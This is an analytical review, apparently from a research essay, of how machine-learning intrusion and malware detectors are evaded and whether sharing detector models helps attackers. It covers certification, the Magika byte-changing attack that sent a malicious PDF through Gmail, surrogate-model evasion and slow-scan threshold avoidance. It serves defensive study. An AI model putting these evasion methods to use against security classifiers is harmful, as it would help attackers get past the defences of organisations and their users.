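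| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3 | 65.0% | 3% | 15% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3 | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| RT-IoT2022 | LLaMA3 | 3.0% | 78% | 76% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3 | 3.6% | 60% | 27% |

Without training on noisy flows, most of the models did no better than guessing. They needed more of this training on RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. Using four noisy copies of each training flow instead of two raised certified accuracy, measured at a smaller distance, from 10% or less to 76% for LLaMA3 and 69% for Qwen3. The advantage of choosing the right features for the noise was smaller than in the table, at between 4 and 19 percentage points, when Li trained a separate model with noise on all features.

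A certificate is stronger evidence than surviving a list of attacks, but this one covers little of what an attacker can do to traffic. It holds only if the directly controlled features are the only ones that change. Padding a packet also changes the flow's bytes per second, which Li doesn't count among those features, so a real altered flow may fall outside the certificate. Li does count TCP flags as directly controllable, but switching one on moves a feature from 0 to 1, which is more than twice the largest certified distance at this noise level.

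Certification is also slow. Certifying 160 flows at three noise levels took one to two hours on a powerful graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per flow at each noise level. At that speed, a million flows would take almost four months at a single noise level. The operator also has to decide whether a flow that gets no answer should raise an alert. If it does, and 8% of harmless flows get no answer, a million harmless flows produce about 80,000 extra alerts. If it doesn't, attackers can try to make the detector give no answer. Li tested only about 40 normal flows per dataset, far too few to measure the false-positive rates that operators need.

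*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts smoothing to traffic by learning a separate amount and shape of noise for each feature. The same noise doesn't suit every feature, because features such as duration and packet count have different meanings and distributions. The method gave tighter robustness guarantees than earlier ones on three systems, including Kitsune. However, the paper summarises robustness as an average over features, which can hide a weak one. If the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.9 in duration but only 0.1 in packet size, the average is 0.5, but an attacker would change the packet size.

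*CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), comes closer to what attackers do, because its certificates cover padding, delays and inserted packets together. They tested it with six models, two datasets and three kinds of attack, and report stronger guarantees than earlier methods with very little loss of accuracy on unaltered traffic. They also combined it with an anomaly detector, so that small changes fall within the certified limits and large ones look abnormal. The combined defence kept a high success rate against attacks of different strengths. A harder test would be an attacker who makes large changes that still look normal, as in a slow scan.

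### Features that are expensive to change

An attacker's options also depend on which features the detector measures, so a defender can try to rely on features that outsiders can't easily alter. Alatawi mentions an earlier study that tested removing changeable features as a defence. Li considers the number of bytes a server sends back to be outside the attacker's control. The tree-based detectors that resisted Zaro's attacks may have relied on such features.

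An attacker can often influence the server's replies, either by requesting a longer page, as with the KU Leuven tree, or by running the server, as with command-and-control traffic. A server-side feature may also be a shortcut that works only in a staged dataset.

A better choice might be a feature that the attacker can change only by making the attack less useful. In the slow port scan, trying one port every 10 seconds hid the scan from a detector that counted connections per minute. A detector that counts the different ports a machine tries in a day would still count 1,000. If its alert threshold is 20, the attacker needs 50 days to finish the scan from that machine without triggering an alert, even with a copy of the detector and its threshold.

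The attacker could instead divide the scan among 50 machines, which also takes resources. The defender has to keep records for longer, and harmless programs that check many ports would raise false alarms unless the operator lists them as exceptions. No experiment described here measures how well such features work against an attacker who knows them, but the reason they should work doesn't depend on keeping the detector secret.

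### Replacing a leaked model

Training a new model after a leak may give little protection. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, an average of 86.6% of attacks computed on a leaked model also fooled its replacement. Their system, Neo, therefore combines each replacement with a filter that detects attacks made for the old model.

To create a new version, Neo trains on the original data plus some unrelated artificial images, different for each version. The versions classify ordinary images almost equally well but differ slightly elsewhere. An attacker who has the old version finds changes that suit it unusually well, and these tend to suit the new version less. The filter measures the difference:

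difference = (loss on the new version) − (loss on the leaked version)

Both losses use the label that the new version chose. As an example with network traffic, suppose the leaked version is 99% sure that an altered flow is benign and the new version is only 60% sure. The losses are 0.01 and 0.51, so the difference is 0.50. For an ordinary flow that the two versions are 98% and 97% sure is benign, the difference is about 0.01. A filter with a threshold of 0.3 flags only the altered flow. After several leaks, Neo compares the new version with every leaked one and uses the largest difference.

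Shan and colleagues tested Neo on four image tasks, including skin cancer and face recognition, against attackers who had all the leaked versions, the filters and a tenth of the training data. After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks while flagging 5% of ordinary images, and at least 98.9% while flagging 1%. They counted a model as recovered if no more than 20% of attacks succeeded. By this standard, Neo recovered from about 7 to 11 leaks, depending on the task and attack, when it flagged 5% of ordinary images, and from about four against PGD when it flagged none. The best alternative they tried recovered from fewer than two.

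Neo was also tested against seven attacks designed to defeat it. Most reduced the number of leaks it could survive by less than one. An attack that tried to imitate Neo's new model versions was more effective, cutting the number for one task from 7.1 to 5.4. Most defences for intrusion detectors have had less serious tests against informed attackers, but nobody has shown that Neo's method works on network traffic.

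The false positives would be a problem there, since flagging 5% of harmless flows on the million-flow network means about 50,000 extra alerts, and even 1% means 10,000. Neo also relies on attackers having no easy way to get a similar model elsewhere, which isn't the case for a detector trained on a public dataset. It also slows down with each leak because it runs every leaked version on each input. After seven leaks, one image took 35 milliseconds instead of 5.

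Neo would also be harder for an exchange group to use, because it works only if the owner knows about the leak and the attacker doesn't have the new version. A single company can move its replacement to a secure server, but a group has to send the replacement to its members. If it doesn't know which of them leaked the old model, it may send the new one and its filter to the attacker. Giving each member a personalised model would limit what one leak reveals, but the group would still need to find the source.

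## The argument that sharing widens the attack surface, premise by premise

Preuveneers and Joosen warned that a shared model can increase the attack surface, and then built a system for sharing models anyway. This isn't inconsistent, because the case against sharing needs four premises:

1. Sharing puts the model in more hands, and some of them belong to attackers or to organisations that attackers have broken into.
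2. Someone who holds the model can evade it more cheaply than an outsider can.
3. Such evasions work on detectors in use, and attackers take the trouble to make them.
4. The harm from this exceeds what defenders gain by sharing.

Someone can accept the first three premises and still decide to share. All four are matters of degree, so the argument may hold for one detector and fail for another.

### More hands, some of them hostile

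Arithmetic supports the first premise. Suppose each organisation independently has a 2% chance per year of leaking the models it holds. If five organisations share a detector, the chance that at least one of them leaks it in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, compared with 2% for a detector that one company keeps to itself. With 40 organisations, the chance is about 55%.

Encryption doesn't rule this out, since one member's stolen password is enough. Preuveneers and Joosen have in mind credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords stolen from other services on a member's account.

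Some attackers want copies of detectors. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a Georgetown University policy brief, cites a report that a unit of China's military was buying foreign antivirus products, probably to take them apart and find ways to evade them. But the example also supports an objection, because the unit could buy the products and didn't need a leak. Where attackers can buy a detector, sharing it gives access to few who couldn't already get it.

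Most models are harder to get than that, according to *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. The model was open to outsiders in 7.7% of cases and closed to them in 75.5%, and the rest gave other answers or none. Leaking a typical closed model would therefore give outsiders access they didn't have. However, the survey covered AI of every kind, and only 13.7% of the participants' companies were in cybersecurity. It also asked only about the access that companies allow, so it doesn't measure theft.

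A small group can also keep track of its copies. According to PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, an organisation that hosts files on its own servers can get some information about who has accessed them. These records may help the owner trace a leak, but they can't retrieve the leaked model.

### What a copy saves the attacker

Google published Magika, a neural network that recognises file types, and also used it in Gmail. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested what an attacker could do with the public copy. Magika analyses files rather than network traffic, but the study is a rare case of researchers attacking a security model whose owner had released the exact weights it was using in production.

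Gmail first compares attachments with known malware. Magika then helps route each file to a specialised scanner, so that a PDF goes to the PDF scanner. If Magika misclassifies the PDF, a scanner made for another file type examines it and may find nothing wrong.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues used the gradient to find which of these bytes most affected Magika's answer, tried replacements, kept the best one and repeated. They changed only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as comments in a PDF. By changing 13 bytes, they could fool Magika 90% of the time on all seven file types they tested.

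They also sent an altered malicious PDF through Gmail to one of their own accounts, with Google's permission, and it arrived. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and had removed ".pdf" from its name because Gmail otherwise seemed to send it straight to the PDF scanner. The delivery proves that the route existed, but one file can't show how often it would have worked.

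The more useful result for the second premise is the difference in the attack's success rate between the published model and a retrained version, which differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training data. With ten changed bytes, the attack succeeded 90% of the time against the published model and 35% of the time against the retrained one. But an attacker could train several stand-ins and look for changes that fooled all of them, and with enough stand-ins this worked almost as well as having the exact model.

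So the copy mainly saved work. Nasr and colleagues collected 20 million files to train their stand-ins. A government agency could do the same, but a small criminal group might give up. Google's openness also helped, because the attacker knew the model's design and had its training code. Someone who had to guess them would probably have done worse.

People can also evade a detector by knowing its domain well. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The participants had no copies of the detectors, but could submit pages and see the scores. Four teams got every page past every detector.

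The winning team of two used 320 queries over 42 days, and spent some of that time waiting to see how their rivals did. The third-place contestant used 608 queries but finished in 12 days. The winners had first planned to build an imitation of the detectors, but dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries. With copies of the real detectors, contestants wouldn't have had to ration queries, but they would still have needed most of the skill in altering a page without changing how it looks.

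How much a copy saves an attacker also depends on how the owner built the model. Hoffman describes "monotonic" classifiers, which learn only signs of malice, so adding harmless-looking content can't lower the score. An attacker with a copy would learn that adding such content doesn't work. Microsoft's antivirus service was using three such models by 2021, alongside other defences. According to Hoffman, monotonic classifiers are less accurate overall. Other kinds of evasion might also still work against them.

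### Whether attackers take the trouble

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory and found few. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector that recognises fake login pages from screenshots. It analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and passed 9,174 that it could not classify with confidence to human analysts. The researchers went through 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the others were unlike anything in the training data.

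Attackers used simple tricks on those 100 pages. They restyled the company's name on 25, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Some left out the logo or the name altogether. Phishers used many of these methods long before machine learning, and none requires a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't tell for certain from a finished page how its maker chose the changes.

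Their sample has another limit, which they don't discuss. It contains only pages the detector was uncertain about. If an attacker had computed a change that made the detector pass a page with high confidence, the analysts would never have seen that page. So although the study is strong evidence that simple tricks are common, it gives weaker support to the claim that sophisticated ones are rare.

One explanation for the simple tricks is that adversarial attacks take more work. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that an attacker who wants to make money needs a tool that produces many different attacks with no common trait that defenders can recognise. Building that tool takes a lot of engineering, he argued, and is harder than computing an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why Sophos should prioritise this threat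 when so many existing attacks already got past detection.

Real systems also have more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence, which checks whether software is posting automatically, whether the account is genuine, whether it behaves like a normal user's, and only then what the post contains. A blocked spammer can't tell which check failed. In some intrusion detection systems, traffic that matches a known signature never reaches the learned model, so fooling the model wouldn't help the attacker. Hoffman argues that laboratory attacks on malware classifiers rarely threaten anyone in practice, because the altered malware stops working or another defence catches it.

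The survey by Grosse and colleagues shows how seldom outsiders have the access that many published attacks require. Outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it in only 4.1% of cases. The share rose to 34.6% when a copy of the model was not required. Participants most often reported that outsiders could submit no queries (36.5%). Eight of the 11 black-box attacks Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only about 29% of participants allowed 100 or more. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but not see outputs, which is roughly the position of someone sending traffic past an intrusion detector.

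As recently as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cited the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It described blind changes, made without any knowledge of the model, as the most practical attacks.

Practitioners may be more worried about attacks on machine learning than they used to be. Surveys from 2020 to 2022 found that most gave these attacks a low priority. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security operations centre staff, many participants raised them without being asked and expressed strong concern. But they were talking about language models in their own tools, and about poisoned data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. Their concern isn't evidence that anyone is evading traffic classifiers.

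AI tools have probably weakened Berlin's argument about cost, since coding assistants can now do much of the engineering. TrustedSec's claim that language models shorten the time needed to understand a security product supports this. It is still unclear how much time these tools save someone trying to evade a network detector, and we can't learn this from the 2022 studies of real attackers' behaviour.

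There are two better replies to the evidence that attackers use simple methods. The first is that this evidence comes mostly from settings where attackers don't have the detector. Nasr and colleagues accept that gradient attacks have rarely caused harm, because other methods are usually easier. But they argue that with Magika's weights available, computing a few bytes was easier than disguising malware in the usual ways. If sharing makes copies of detectors common, attackers may use gradient attacks more often.

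A copy also helps people who never compute a gradient. A phisher could test 50 ways of blurring a logo against a stolen detector and use the one that scores lowest. Reading the limit on reply size off the KU Leuven decision tree doesn't require a gradient either. So the third premise may be true even if real attackers don't compute gradients.

### Detection logic that anyone can read

Defenders have published detection logic for decades, and attackers can read it. Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system, has free community rules, and Sigma, an open format for log-search rules, has a large public collection. The security company Elastic publishes detection rules for its own product because it believes that customers should be able to see what protects them and that outsiders can help find gaps.

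Public Snort rules are a helpful precedent, but each one usually describes a single attack or family of attacks. An attacker who reads a rule learns how to avoid it, but an operator can add private rules that the attacker hasn't seen. A learned model may classify every kind of traffic, so an attacker with a copy can test any attack against it. The long survival of public rules also doesn't prove that they're harmless, since nobody sees the attacks that succeeded because someone had read the rules.

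Researchers have released malware classifiers too. EMBER, from 2018, combined data on 1.1 million Windows files with a trained model, and SOREL-20M, which Sophos and ReversingLabs released in 2020, did the same with about 20 million files. Their makers wanted to give researchers a common benchmark, because companies had kept most malware data to themselves and nobody could compare results. Because these were baseline models for research, they are a good precedent for publishing a model to study but a much weaker one for publishing the model that guards a network.

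The legal scholar Peter Swire proposed a way to tell such cases apart in a 2004 paper, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. A hidden defence works best against the first attack. Its secrecy loses value as attacks become more frequent and as attackers learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Secrecy keeps more of its value if the defender can change the defence between attacks.

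By this account, hiding a popular antivirus model achieves little, because thousands of attackers can test files against the product at home and sell each other the results. Secrecy does much more to protect a detector that one hospital built for its own network, because an intruder rarely learns what it flagged and has few people to compare notes with. Publishing the hospital's model would also bring less outside help, since few others could use it. Swire also recognised cases in which disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders. Exchanging detectors seems to be one of these, and the usual answer is to share with people who can use the information for defence and try to keep it from everyone else.

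Because Google had published Magika, researchers could study it, find the weakness and help fix it. However, the fix was to stop running the published model and use a private version instead. Nasr and colleagues first tried smaller differences between the two versions, such as a different architecture or choice of bytes, but an attacker who trained enough stand-in models could overcome them. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of ten bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15.

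They solved this by scrambling the bytes with a secret key before the private model reads them. They used a single round of the cipher AES, because more rounds made the model much less accurate. Against the scrambled model, an attacker who had trained 512 stand-in models with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses it. Nasr and colleagues say the public version no longer gives an attacker an advantage against the private one, though someone with the key and the private weights could still succeed.

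It's unclear whether this would work for traffic. Magika can still recognise file types after scrambling, perhaps because the types differ so much, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that models would tolerate scrambling as well on harder tasks. A sharing group would also face the same choice as with KIDS. It could share one key, which a single leak would expose, or use separate keys, which would require each member to train its own model.

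### Official advice

MITRE ATLAS recommends limiting the public release of data, algorithms, model designs and saved models that an organisation uses in production. CIRCL's copy of the recommendations, *mitre atlas course of action*, extends this to anything "representative of those used in production". That would cover a model similar to the running detector, and Nasr and colleagues' results with stand-in models suggest that this is sensible. The reason for the recommendation, according to PromptRiskDB's copy, is that attackers can use public material to build a stand-in, and if the material includes parts of the production model, they can prepare adversarial inputs directly.

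Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. One theme of its *Principles for the security of machine learning* is to "minimise an adversary's knowledge". According to a summary by DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, the updated principles include protecting information that could help someone attack the model and logging what users do.

The same agency is also concerned that vulnerabilities are hard to spot without open information about a model's training data and methods, Tech Monitor reported. Under international guidelines from November 2023, available from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, developers should embrace "radical transparency". The guidelines also include advice on sharing information. A developer can be open about security problems without publishing any weights, so the two kinds of advice don't have to conflict.

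None of this guidance forbids a vetted group from exchanging models. The MITRE recommendations concern public release, and their wording is "limit" rather than "stop". They list ways to reduce a risk but don't compare that risk with what defenders would lose by following them, so they support the first two premises but don't show whether the fourth is true.

### When sharing loses

Whether the harm exceeds the gain depends on numbers that differ from group to group. Suppose, using invented figures, that sharing raises the percentage of ordinary attacks a detector catches from 80% to 92%. Some attackers are adaptive, meaning they alter their attacks to evade this particular detector. Without a copy of it, they get past it in 40% of the cases where it would otherwise have caught them, and a leaked copy raises this to 90%.

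Let D be the detection rate for ordinary attacks, E the evasion rate and a the share of attacks that come from adaptive attackers. The share of all attacks that the detector catches is then

caught = D × (1 − a × E)

If 10% of attacks are adaptive, the detector catches 0.80 × 0.96 = 76.8% without sharing and 0.92 × 0.91 = 83.7% with it, so sharing wins. If half are adaptive, it catches 64.0% without sharing and only 50.6% with it. The two results are equal when

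a = (0.92 − 0.80) / (0.92 × 0.90 − 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 0.24

Sharing is therefore worse than not sharing once adaptive attackers make up more than about 24% of attacks. If the 40% and 90% evasion rates are shares of all altered attacks, including those the detector would have missed anyway, the break-even point falls to about 19%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Sharing loses when adaptive attacks exceed |
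|---|---|
| Original figures | 24% |
| Sharing raises detection only to 86% | 13% |
| Sharing raises detection to 100% | 34% |
| Adaptive attackers already evade 70% without a copy | 45% |
| A copy raises evasion only to 60% | 52% |
| A copy raises evasion only to 47% | Never |

As long as sharing improves detection at all, the extra evasion that a copy makes possible matters most. Even perfect detection of ordinary attacks would raise the break-even point only to 34%. If a copy adds only a few percentage points to the evasion rate, sharing is better however many attackers are adaptive. The increase could be that small because the model is hard to evade even with a copy, or because attackers can already evade it without one.

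The original figures also assume that the model has leaked. With the 2% annual risk per member, a group of 40 has a 55% chance of a leak, which brings the average evasion rate under sharing to about 68% and the break-even point to 40%. For a group of five, the average evasion rate is about 45%, and sharing is better whatever proportion of attacks is adaptive. These averages assume that every leak lasts all year and reaches every adaptive attacker. They also assume that five members learn as much from each other as 40 do, which probably overstates the benefit of sharing for the small group.

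Some attacks do more damage than others, and this can change the result as much as the evasion rate does. Someone who studies a particular detector is probably after something valuable. If a successful adaptive attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, sharing becomes the worse choice in the original example once adaptive attacks exceed 3% of the total. The phishing study doesn't show whether a group's share of adaptive attacks is above 3%. About 2% of the pages that the researchers reviewed looked evasive, but those were pages the detector was unsure about, not a sample of all attacks.

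The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the shared model flags more harmless traffic than the old one, operators will have to raise its threshold, and some of the gain from 80% to 92% will disappear.

Sharing may also help some members of a group and harm others. Hoffman warns that a vendor whose customers mostly face opportunistic criminals may tune its models for those criminals and leave a customer open to a targeted attack. For example, a chain of shops and a defence ministry could share a detector when 1% of attacks on the shops and 30% of attacks on the ministry are adaptive. By the original figures, the shops would catch more attacks by sharing and the ministry would catch fewer.
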